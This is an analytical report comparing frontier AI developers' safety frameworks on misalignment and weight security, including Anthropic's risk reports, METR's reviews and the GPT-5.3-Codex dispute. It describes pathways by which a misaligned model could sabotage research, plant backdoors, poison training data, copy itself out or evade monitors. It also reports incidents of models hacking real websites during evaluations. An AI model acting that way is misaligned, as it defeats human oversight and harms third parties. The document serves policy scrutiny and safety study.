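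In version 3.1, from April 2026, Google merged misalignment and AI research into one area of risk and replaced the two levels with one, called Stealth and Situational Awareness. Its definition is almost word for word that of the old level 1. A model reaches this level if Google cannot rule out that it would get around basic oversight and significantly undermine human control.

Once a model reaches this level, Google promises to periodically assess the misalignment risk that remains after safeguards. These assessments may consider the model's inclinations, its abilities and the company's defenses. They will also cover high-risk internal uses, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. If Google finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it will add safeguards, such as chain-of-thought monitoring. An internal governance body must also accept the remaining risk before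 Google releases the model or puts it to a high-risk internal use.

Google asks for more at its two research thresholds, for models that accelerate or automate AI research.

| | Stealth and Situational Awareness | The two research thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Harm Google associates with the level | Significant but not severe | Severe |
| Assessment of remaining risk | Periodic, and before release or high-risk internal use | Before release or high-risk internal use |
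| Safety case | Not required | Required |
| Recommended security level | None, only "adequate" security | Level 3 or level 4 |
| Alert threshold for early warning | None | Yes |

The lack of a safety case matters most, because Google's safety cases must be "assessable", meaning a reviewer can go through the argument and reject a step. A risk assessment could be just as rigorous, but Google doesn't require it to be. Google also says it aims to tell governments about models that pose an unmitigated danger to the public, but this aim covers only the higher thresholds.

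Still, version 3.1 improves on version 3.0, which did not require Google to assess a stealthy model. But it drops the old level 2, which was the threshold for the point at which monitoring stops working. A model that can fool a chain-of-thought monitor now falls in the same tier as one that can only get around basic oversight. In version 3.0, Google at least told readers that this difference would need a new kind of safeguard. Google could argue that its periodic assessments include its defenses and would pick up the difference, and they might.

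Google classes a model that could "significantly" undermine human control as less than a severe risk. It reasons that misalignment risks may begin at this level and become severe only when the model is also very good at AI research. This is plausible for a stealthy model with few other talents, but less so for one that is also an expert hacker. Google's cyber threshold concerns people who misuse a model, so a model that crossed both the cyber and misalignment thresholds would need a safety case about misuse, but only the periodic assessments for misalignment.

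Google may also skip assessing whether its safeguards are good enough if it judges that a model is "very unlikely" to have the inclinations that would make it dangerous. This exception is hard to use safely because the level applies to models that can get around basic oversight, and their inclinations are the hardest to observe. The misalignment rules are stricter than the misuse rules in one respect. Google may consider competitors' weaker protection when it judges its safeguards against misuse, but it lists no such factor for misalignment. That is the right choice, because a model that sabotages Google's own work does the same damage whether or not another company's model is unsafe.

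### Anthropic's affirmative case

Anthropic's early policy had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning a model's ability to survive on its own, for example by copying itself and acquiring resources. Until October 2024, reaching the threshold would have triggered stricter safeguards. Anthropic then made it a "checkpoint" that would prompt only further testing and faster preparation. It had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not require the ASL-3 standard. In the same revision, it added a threshold for models that significantly advance AI development, and in March 2025 it split that threshold in two. The lower one, AI R&D-4, covered models that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work.

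If a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate and relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had mitigated them. Anthropic bore the burden of proof and could not rely only on nothing having gone wrong so far. But Anthropic would also decide whether a model had crossed the threshold and whether the explanation was good enough.

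On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but added that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a Sabotage Risk Report on the model. When it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised to write such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable.

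This was a sensible way around a bad threshold. Staff could argue for months about whether a model can replace a junior researcher, but the report would be useful either way. Anthropic did more here than its policy required. But it had promised the report at a product launch, outside the policy, and whether a model is "clearly" more capable is also a matter of judgment.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the affirmative case as a requirement. In version 3.4, its successor is an entry headed "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". This covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Such systems meet the threshold if they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. Anthropic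 expects this to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with its successor's training or with the evidence about its successor's safety. Because the threshold depends on use as well as ability, one company could cross it while another with an equally capable model did not.

For such systems, Anthropic plans to describe their abilities and inclinations, its own monitoring and the overall level of risk in its Risk Reports. It recommends something more demanding to the industry, namely that a developer make a "strong argument" that its systems will not carry out sabotage of this kind. The argument can be simple at first and rest mostly on what the models are unable to do. As that becomes less convincing, Anthropic expects developers to combine several kinds of support:

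- limits on what models can reach inside the company, and review of the code they write
- tests showing that a model could not commit sabotage without anyone noticing
- monitoring or restriction of how the company uses its models
- evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive, manipulate or sabotage.

Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation continually but won't guarantee it, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. That concern is fair, but it is also a reason one might want a firm commitment about what happens if the argument fails, and the plan doesn't include one. Anthropic would fulfill its plan for this threshold even if a Risk Report described a high risk of sabotage, as long as the description was candid and detailed.

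The old and new rules are therefore hard to rank. The old policy required an affirmative case from Anthropic only once a model could automate a junior researcher's work, and Anthropic never judged that Opus 4.6 could. The new policy requires it to report on the risk every few months for models with at least a moderate capacity for subterfuge. The new duty applies much earlier, but Anthropic no longer has to show that it has dealt with the risk.

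The strong argument can still become binding on Anthropic, but only for models that cross its threshold for automated research. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors with such a model, it must have the argument or delay. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make strong arguments of their own, it must match their overall level of protection or delay. Neither requirement applies in the case that seems most likely in a race, where a competitor is close behind and its safety measures are poor or unknown. Anthropic has then promised only to follow its own plan, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in circumstances outside these two requirements.

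That plan does become more demanding at the research threshold. Anthropic will systematically assess its models' behavior and inclinations, and will test its own auditing methods using red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings). It will also use AI to search the logs of its development work for concerning behavior by people and models. It recommends that developers across the industry consider whether AI systems have tampered with the evidence about themselves, because by this stage those systems might be doing much of the research behind the developers' risk assessments.

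### OpenAI's five claims

OpenAI lists five claims it could make to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, and gives examples of the evidence it might use. It doesn't have to establish all five, but every plausible known route to severe harm must be covered by at least one of them.

| Claim | What it means | Example of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of autonomous capability | The model can't carry out the harm by itself | Tests of whether it can act alone over long periods |
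| Value alignment | It applies human values in new situations and shows few signs of deception | Red-teamers create situations that probe the limits of its values |
| Instruction alignment | It follows instructions, and the instructions rule out severe harm | Large-scale use or tests in realistic settings |
| Reliable and robust system oversight | People and AI monitors detect and stop harmful actions | Red-teamers train a hostile agent and measure how often monitors catch it |
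| System architecture | The model lacks the access or permissions it would need | Tests of whether it can break weaker versions of the real controls |

The list is more informative than anything comparable in Google's framework because it sets out different ways a model could be safe and what evidence might count against each. The claims about values and instructions require OpenAI to know how a model will behave in situations it hasn't tested, but the claims about oversight and architecture don't, since monitoring and access restrictions can work even on a misaligned model. An auditor could repeat the test with the hostile agent and count the results.

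The list sets no precise standard for how well the safeguards must work. Monitors should catch harmful behavior "with a high recall rate", meaning they should miss little of it, and signs of deception should be "sufficiently minimal". OpenAI says it identifies a threshold of effectiveness for each safeguard it selects, but the framework doesn't include these thresholds. Like OpenAI's security controls, the list is also only illustrative, and OpenAI warns that many of the techniques need more research.

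OpenAI tracks three capability categories, but at the High level it requires these safeguards only for cybersecurity, and only for "large-scale internal deployment". Its reason is that a model able to break out of its restricted environment or disable its monitors could compromise OpenAI's ability to deal with every other risk. That justifies including cybersecurity, but it is a poor reason to leave out self-improvement, where OpenAI requires only security controls at the High level. A model reaches High in self-improvement when it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Such a model would be writing much of the company's code, and Anthropic worries about sabotage in that situation.

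A second provision might fill the gap. OpenAI keeps a separate list of abilities it is still researching, including long-range autonomy. A model has this ability if it can carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient for a severe threat, such as a cyberattack. If a model with long-range autonomy is also High in any tracked category, OpenAI may require a report on its safeguards against misalignment. But the provision is headed "Potential response", so it is unclear whether OpenAI has promised anything.

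### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was a precaution, because the company had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could no longer rule it out. The model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three hacking evaluations, which used security contests, flaws in real web applications and attacks on a simulated network.

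Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and, by doing so, violating California's Senate Bill 53. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put the required misalignment safeguards in place before deployment (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

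The disagreement comes from the layout of a table in which OpenAI describes each threshold's risk in one column and the required safeguards in the next. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the risk column. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment and doesn't mention autonomy.

OpenAI can argue that the safeguards exist to reduce the risk described beside them, so they aren't needed for a model that lacks long-range autonomy and therefore doesn't pose that risk. The critics can answer that a reader who wants to know what OpenAI must do will look in the column of requirements. That column already limits one safeguard to external deployment and another to large-scale internal deployment, so OpenAI could easily have added a condition about autonomy. The critics' reading fits the wording better,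 but OpenAI's fits the table's apparent purpose, and the framework has no rule for choosing between them.

The readings differ less in practice than they appear to. The first of OpenAI's five claims is that a model lacks the ability to act autonomously, and OpenAI proposes tests of long-range autonomy as evidence for it. Even on the critics' reading, OpenAI could perhaps have met the requirement by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, though it would have had to make that case in a report on its safeguards, and its Safety Advisory Group would have had to find the case sufficient. On OpenAI's reading, the same finding means that the requirement never applied.

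Either way, much depends on how well OpenAI can measure autonomy, and it has acknowledged that it has no definitive test. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy in proxy evaluations, which measure related abilities, and that internal experts had confirmed the result. The Midas Project objected that this proves little, because OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI assumed that the model had dangerous hacking abilities because it couldn't rule them out, but it seems to have assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because tests hadn't shown it. If it had treated autonomy the same way as hacking, it would probably have needed the safeguards on either reading.

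Outsiders also couldn't see whether the trigger had occurred. The framework doesn't define the large-scale use inside OpenAI that triggers the requirement, and a public release isn't evidence of such use. OpenAI's engineers may well have used its best coding model widely, but the Midas Project couldn't establish this from published documents.

Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires little more of companies than following plans they write themselves. Violations can cost millions of dollars. California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation. The clause came up again in July, after OpenAI's models broke into the company Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), Johnston argued that those models plainly had long-range autonomy,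 so the safeguards were required even under OpenAI's own reading of the clause.

### xAI's honesty threshold

xAI used to have a numerical threshold, which would seem to prevent this kind of dispute. The threshold was a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on the MASK benchmark, but xAI dropped the figure in June 2026, according to Zhu.

The old threshold was easy to check, but it may not have meant much. A model that lied 49% of the time would have been just within the limit. If each answer was independent of the others, the chance of ten honest answers in a row would be about 1 in 840. Nobody could rely on such a model to report on its own work, let alone on the safety of its successor.

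Lowering the limit would have helped less than one might expect. A model that lied in 1% of its answers would have a 63% chance of lying at least once in 100 answers. For misalignment, what a model lies about matters more than how often it lies. A model that occasionally invents a source may be less dangerous than one that lies only about whether it has altered the training data.

A numerical threshold makes a misalignment commitment meaningful only if it measures something closely tied to the harm and the company has a reason for setting it at that level. xAI's threshold was weak on both counts, but any reader could see how lax it was, which isn't possible with vaguer commitments.

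Numbers can also be ambiguous. Anthropic's threshold for automated research refers to a doubling of the rate of AI progress. After version 3.0 was published, readers pointed out that this could mean twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant progress. In its current policy's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms, so effective scale grows by a factor of 9. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' growth, a factor of 81.

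Even this threshold didn't make clear whether a model had crossed it if AI tools greatly sped up progress but other factors slowed it, leaving the overall rate constant. Anthropic decided in July that such a model had not, and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic's number also only helps determine when its commitments apply. None of the three leading developers' frameworks contains a figure for how much protection against a misaligned model is enough.

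### The six questions applied to misalignment

This section compares Google's Stealth and Situational Awareness level, Anthropic's own plan for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and OpenAI's misalignment requirement for models with High cybersecurity capability.

| Question | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | Google can't rule out that a model would significantly undermine human control | People rely heavily on systems that could plausibly commit catastrophic sabotage | Large-scale internal use of a model that is High in cybersecurity and, on OpenAI's reading, has long-range autonomy |
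| What must be done? | Assess the remaining risk and add safeguards if it is unacceptable | Describe the systems, the monitoring and the level of risk | Cover every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one of five claims |
| What counts as enough? | An "acceptable" risk, which Google doesn't define | A description; the "strong argument" is only a recommendation | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
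| By when? | Before release or high-risk internal use, then at unstated intervals | Every three to six months, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | Before large-scale internal use |
| What exit clauses apply? | Google may judge the model very unlikely to have dangerous inclinations | Anthropic doesn't guarantee that it will meet its recommendation | Requirements may fall if a competitor's safeguards are weaker, on three conditions |
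| Who could tell, from what evidence? | Google's governance bodies, from internal assessments | Anyone can see whether a report appeared; staff can judge its accuracy | The Safety Advisory Group, from internal reports; the public gets summaries |

Anthropic's clause requires the least and is the easiest to check, because readers only need to see whether a report is late. OpenAI's requires the most, since it calls for working safeguards and describes what they might be, but the company and its critics disagree about when it applies. Google's applies in a broad range of circumstances and requires the company to act on bad findings, but Google decides which findings count as bad.

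Because the triggers differ, developers could treat the same model very differently. For example, a model might be stealthy and an expert hacker but mediocre at AI research. If it could work alone for long periods, OpenAI would need safeguards against misalignment before using it widely inside the company. Google would need a periodic assessment and a decision that the remaining risk was acceptable, but no safety case on misalignment. Anthropic would need to describe the risk in its next report if it relied heavily on the model.

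A model could be excellent at AI research but poor at hacking. If such a model substantially accelerated AI progress, Google would require a safety case and recommend level 3 security. Anthropic would again describe the risk, and would have further obligations if the model could replace its whole research staff. If the model reached OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, OpenAI would have to secure its weights, but would have no explicit duty to guard against the model itself unless the "potential response" for long-range autonomy applied.

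## What outsiders can verify about each kind of promise

OpenAI's auditors can search its access logs for logins without multi-factor authentication, but the public has only what companies publish, the models they release, and news reports when something goes wrong. The public may therefore have to take a promise on trust even when an auditor could check it in an afternoon.

Outsiders can check a few promises without an auditor, such as those about the timing of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Each report describes the company's models up to a coverage date, which may fall no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026 with a coverage date of 15 July, exactly 30 days earlier. Outsiders can therefore confirm that the company kept this promise, but they can't tell from the dates whether the report's contents are right.

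### Why evidence about security stays private

The best evidence on whether weight security works is in the reports of penetration testers, specialists whom a company pays to try to break in. These reports stay with the company, its testers and its auditors because publishing them would help attackers. They describe each way in with enough detail for engineers to close it, which is also enough for a thief to use it. Even after the repairs, attackers could learn from a report how the network is laid out and what mistakes the company's engineers tend to make.

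Anthropic's policy lets the company redact a Risk Report to withhold information that people could exploit to cause harm, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or for legal reasons. The company promises to mark each redaction and to try to give a brief reason. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), a public list of dated safety goals, also has redactions, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about current protections. Employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, can read the full text.

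The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold details of security controls but a weaker reason to withhold test results. Cryptographers publish their algorithms and keep only the keys secret, because a design that many hostile experts have failed to break is safer than an untested one. A developer could likewise announce that ten experienced testers had spent three months trying to copy its weights and had failed, without describing its controls. But if the testers succeeded one year, the developer would have to admit it or stop reporting results, and thieves would infer from either that this was a good time to try.

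The public also can't infer much about a developer's security from the absence of known thefts. If a criminal posted stolen weights online, outsiders would know the security had failed, but an intelligence service would keep its copy secret.

Misalignment is easier to investigate from outside than security, at least in models that a company has released. Anyone with an account can test whether such a model lies or cheats on a task, but outsiders may not break into a data center to test its security. Publishing alignment test results also gives thieves little help, though developers still have reasons to withhold some information. In its pilot sabotage risk report, Anthropic (2025) redacted passages that would have directly increased the risk of misuse or revealed commercially sensitive information.

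### How much Anthropic publishes on each

Anthropic's reports give less space to weight security than to misalignment. Its February 2026 Risk Report runs to more than a hundred pages, of which about two cover weight security, while the case on misalignment is far longer. One of the report's appendices is redacted in full. The April update on the alignment risk of Claude Mythos Preview has about six pages on how Anthropic reviews the model's activity after the fact, including tests of the monitors and an analysis of how well they work, and about one page on weight security. The Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6 covers weight security at the end, on page 52, with an overview and a list of notable controls.

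The April update and the sabotage report are about what models might do, so one wouldn't expect much in them about theft. The February report is a fairer comparison because Anthropic's policy requires every Risk Report to describe both security and alignment measures and discuss their effectiveness.

Developers can disclose some security weaknesses despite the need for secrecy. In its own August report, Anthropic described its defenses against distillation as "not yet highly robust", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's commentary. Distillation means training another model on a model's answers, which copies some of its abilities without access to its weights. Attackers learn little from this admission that they couldn't discover by attempting distillation themselves.

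### The misalignment argument of August 2026

Anthropic's case on misalignment is detailed enough for readers to dispute it step by step, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) does at length in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic's argument begins with eight pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. The model might hold back effort on safety research, actively undermine that research, plant backdoors in code, or poison its successors' training data. It might also copy itself out of the company, keep running inside the company without authorization, sabotage research at other AI developers, or distort decisions within major governments.

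Anthropic then divides the risk by the type of misalignment that might cause it. Some misalignment is already known. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, showing up across a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, appearing only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each type, Anthropic breaks the risk into three factors:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would cause × share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop

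The equation is true by definition, and Anthropic doesn't put numbers into it. Anthropic's argument rests on claims about the factors, each with a level of confidence stated in words. Anthropic considers severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about "very unlikely". It also rates the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment as low, but with less confidence. Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if pervasive misalignment did exist without its knowledge.

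Most of this depends on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around oversight without leaving signs. The evidence is that in tests the models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, omitting things from their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving only when they are unlikely to be caught.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before any testing, that a new model is pervasively misaligned, and that tests catch 90% of misaligned models and never flag a sound one. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to about 1.1%. If monitoring also stops 90% of the harm, the first and third factors multiply to about 0.11%. Now suppose the model is better at hiding, so that tests catch only half of misaligned models and monitoring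 stops only half of the harm. The company would observe exactly what it did before, but the chance of misalignment after a pass would be 5.3% and the product would be 2.6%, or 24 times as much.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic lists as a concern that it could be wrong about covert capabilities, and notes that many of its other claims would then fail too. It also limits the argument to present models, including an internal one called Model 2, and to harm from misaligned behavior rather than honest mistakes or sloppy code.

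Anthropic now rates the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in February. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic said its arguments "likely still support" the old rating but that it was less certain of them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) added that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Raising the rating was sensible, since the world had turned out less predictable than the argument assumed. But neither rating corresponds to a probability, so readers can't tell how many more incidents would raise it again.

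### What readers can do with the argument

Mowshowitz accepts several of the claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities for now. He rejects the claim that the eight pathways are sufficient, because Anthropic prepared its defenses with those pathways in mind, and doing well against them is weak evidence about dangers nobody listed. He also thinks the scope leaves out harm that a model causes incidentally while pursuing another aim. He interprets much of what happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face as harm of this kind.

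He objects most sharply to Anthropic's confidence that it would notice. In three incidents, Anthropic's models hacked real websites during evaluations that unintentionally gave them internet access. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote in a letter to the company that the earliest incident took place in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Mythos 5 had recognized that its action would be an attack if its surroundings were real, and then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation".

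These incidents weaken the claim that safeguards would stop most of the harm, because that requires a person or program to check the transcripts in time. They don't show that the models have covert capabilities, since the evidence was in the transcripts and Anthropic found it once it looked.

Redwood Research, which studies how to control misaligned AI, has similarly disputed Anthropic's April argument that its assessment would probably have detected any coherent misalignment in Mythos Preview. These critics could each find a weak step without special access because the arguments were published. No developer has published an argument of comparable length for why its weights are safe from theft.

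Readers can test the logic, but many of the facts are known only inside the company. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, so outsiders can't run their own tests on it. They also depend on the company to report its own failures. In August, Anthropic disclosed the failure mentioned in The Next Web's headline. It had run contractors' exchanges for eleven months without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The public could not have discovered this, and Anthropic itself had not noticed it earlier.

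Anthropic also had Claude review the August draft for omissions and excessive redaction. Claude raised a concern, which Mowshowitz shares, that a company that knows how it will measure alignment may end up training its models to do well on the measurement. The criticism is useful, but Claude can't count as an outside reviewer because Anthropic trained it.

### METR's reviews

METR has been able to check more than ordinary readers can, because Anthropic shows it private material. It saw all the redacted text in the 2025 pilot report, and Anthropic asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

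Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, along with other materials, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR found the evidence "generally clearly represented" but thought more analysis would improve the report in some places. It first reviewed the 11 February version, then a second version that Anthropic sent on 3 March. METR expected the public report to change in line with the second version and promised a further review if any other changes affected its opinion.

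METR was more critical of the February Risk Report's section on automated research, where Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) states, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR found fault with the survey evidence, among other things, though the conclusion could still be true. Anthropic again planned changes, and METR (2026) published an updated review that anticipated them.

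After the August report, METR spent about 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data, interviewed employees, and compared the public version of the report with the private one. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in Anthropic's AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

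Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving the public more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and might help others go faster. Secrecy therefore affects safety arguments as well as weight security, and a company will want to hide more of a safety argument when it depends more on how fast the company's research is going.

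Readers who rely on METR's verdict have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement because METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it model access and computing credits. METR can also tell readers how much the redactions matter. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to METR's conclusions.

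In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that METR can publish its findings without prior approval, with limited redactions for matters such as customer data and model architecture. METR can examine incidents and safety practices as well as models, so it could catch gaps between what Anthropic writes and what it does.

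### When Anthropic must accept outside review

Most of this scrutiny has been voluntary. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes it has crossed the threshold for automated research. A report is significantly redacted if someone who reads only the public version can't meaningfully assess whether its conclusions are right. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each make that judgment.

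The Trust can also request a review at any time. It did not do so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz.

Anthropic thus decides whether the first condition is met, and that decision may soon matter. Mowshowitz reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" part of the threshold. McCandlish promised in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands. If Anthropic agrees with Cotra, external review becomes compulsory for any significantly redacted report that covers such a model, but if it disagrees, review remains optional no matter how much of the report is redacted.

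A compulsory review would cover security, because Anthropic must show every section of the report to at least one reviewer and may withhold material only if the law requires it or if it is necessary to protect Anthropic's legal rights. The policy's criteria for reviewers include expertise in testing models for dangerous abilities and inclinations, but not expertise in protecting computer systems. Anthropic may split the report among several reviewers, so it could add a security specialist, but it has not promised to.

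About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third-party review of its procedural compliance. A reviewer could establish that Anthropic published its reports on time, shared the unredacted versions with at least 200 employees and briefed the Trust, but would not judge whether a criminal gang could steal the weights or whether the models are safe to rely on. The policy doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing the findings.

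### Security and alignment goals in the Roadmap

The Frontier Safety Roadmap allows a more direct comparison because it sets goals for both security and alignment, and Anthropic reports on both. Anthropic has published the old versions in *Previous goals* (2026). The alignment goals refer to Claude's Constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave.

| Goal | Target date | Test of completion | Stated confidence | Outcome |
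|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security: start "moonshot" research projects | 1 April 2026 | One to three projects begun, with further goals and dates | High | Two projects begun by 2 April |
| Security: study an extremely secure research environment | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | An inventory of components and a first analysis of costs and timelines | None | "Broadly achieved" |
| Security: show which weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | A working prototype | None | Achieved |
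| Alignment: check training data against the Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Review of a representative sample, described in Risk Reports | Moderate | Done at first, then no longer routine |
| Alignment: assess models' behavior and test the assessments | 1 October 2026 | Published findings, use of interpretability, "thoroughly" red-teamed arguments | High, but moderate for interpretability | Published, with less red-teaming than intended |

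The security goals have clearer tests, such as whether a company has built a prototype, partly because the goals are modest. Anthropic promised to study an isolated research environment, not to move its models into one. It postponed that study by four and a half months to concentrate on broader security improvements, saying it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. When it declared the goal broadly achieved, it added that it had mostly tested how much isolation reduced productivity and had not focused on matching physical security. Outsiders can read this account but can't inspect the prototype.

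Outsiders can see more of the alignment work. Anthropic publishes its assessments in its system cards, the safety documents released with new models, so readers can check whether the assessments use interpretability. They can't determine whether Anthropic's red-teaming was thorough, because the goal didn't define "thorough", but Anthropic volunteered that it had done less than it intended.

On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic retired the alignment goal without replacing it. It wants more time to consider which goals are most effective. It has stopped routinely checking samples of training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Stopping may be a sensible way to save effort, but the check was designed to find inconsistencies that Claude itself could detect, so a clean result is little evidence that there are no subtler ones.

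The one remaining promise with a deadline is Anthropic's commitment to update the public Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model it trained on a new version. Until July, the 90 days ran from the relevant internal update. Anthropic described the change as a clarification, but the change lets the company train a model on a revised Constitution for months before the 90 days begin.

The Roadmap now has a dated goal for security but none solely for alignment. Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027, though only an auditor, not the public, could count how many were complete. Anthropic also plans to have central logs of its AI development by 1 January 2027, which serve both security and alignment.

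### Whether the ranking changes

Even an auditor with full access can check security promises more easily than promises about misalignment, because records can establish whether a control was in use. Both the auditor and the company have to rely on judgment to decide whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has tested.

At Anthropic the ranking reverses when the public does the checking, because outsiders can examine more about misalignment than about weight security. Readers get a long argument about misalignment, admissions of its weak points, and METR's criticism of parts of the risk reporting. On weight security they get a short description of controls. They still can't verify that the models are aligned, but they can verify that Anthropic has made its case and judge how good it is.

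The reversal doesn't apply in the same way to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose frameworks leave the assessment of misalignment mainly to internal bodies. METR's pilot gave the public an independent view of misalignment risk at both companies, but neither framework requires the company to take part in another.

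## What outside assessments conclude about the imbalance

Organizations that grade AI developers on safety don't usually separate promises about security from promises about misalignment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the two separately for all twelve companies with a framework. Ten scored higher for their security measures than for their measures against loss of control, the paper's term for the risk from misaligned models. The other two, xAI and Naver, scored zero for both.

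The researchers work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, giving 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each. A company gets 0% if it doesn't mention a subject, and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps. Firm wording such as "we will" earns more than "we may consider". Two researchers did the first round of scoring, and two others checked all 780 scores for consistency.

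Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because SaferAI chose a standard from industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades. But a company that copied the best wording its peers had published on each criterion would have scored about three times the median.

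### Scores for each company

Some of the criteria concern the standard a company sets for how well its protection must work once a model reaches a threshold. Others concern the measures it will take to meet that standard. Stelling and colleagues scored both kinds of criteria for security and for loss of control.

| Company | Standard for security | Standard for loss of control | Security measures | Loss-of-control measures |
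|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30% | 10% | 40% | 14% |
| OpenAI | 5% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| G42 | 45% | 0% | 34% | 2% |
| Meta | 38% | 0% | 10% | 8% |
| Google DeepMind | 63% | 25% | 25% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 49% | 5% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 74% | 10% |
| xAI | 13% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Nvidia | 13% | 0% | 30% | 7% |
| Magic | 25% | 0% | 6% | 5% |
| Naver | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 13% | 0% | 19% | 0% |
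| Median | 25% | 0% | 28% | 6% |

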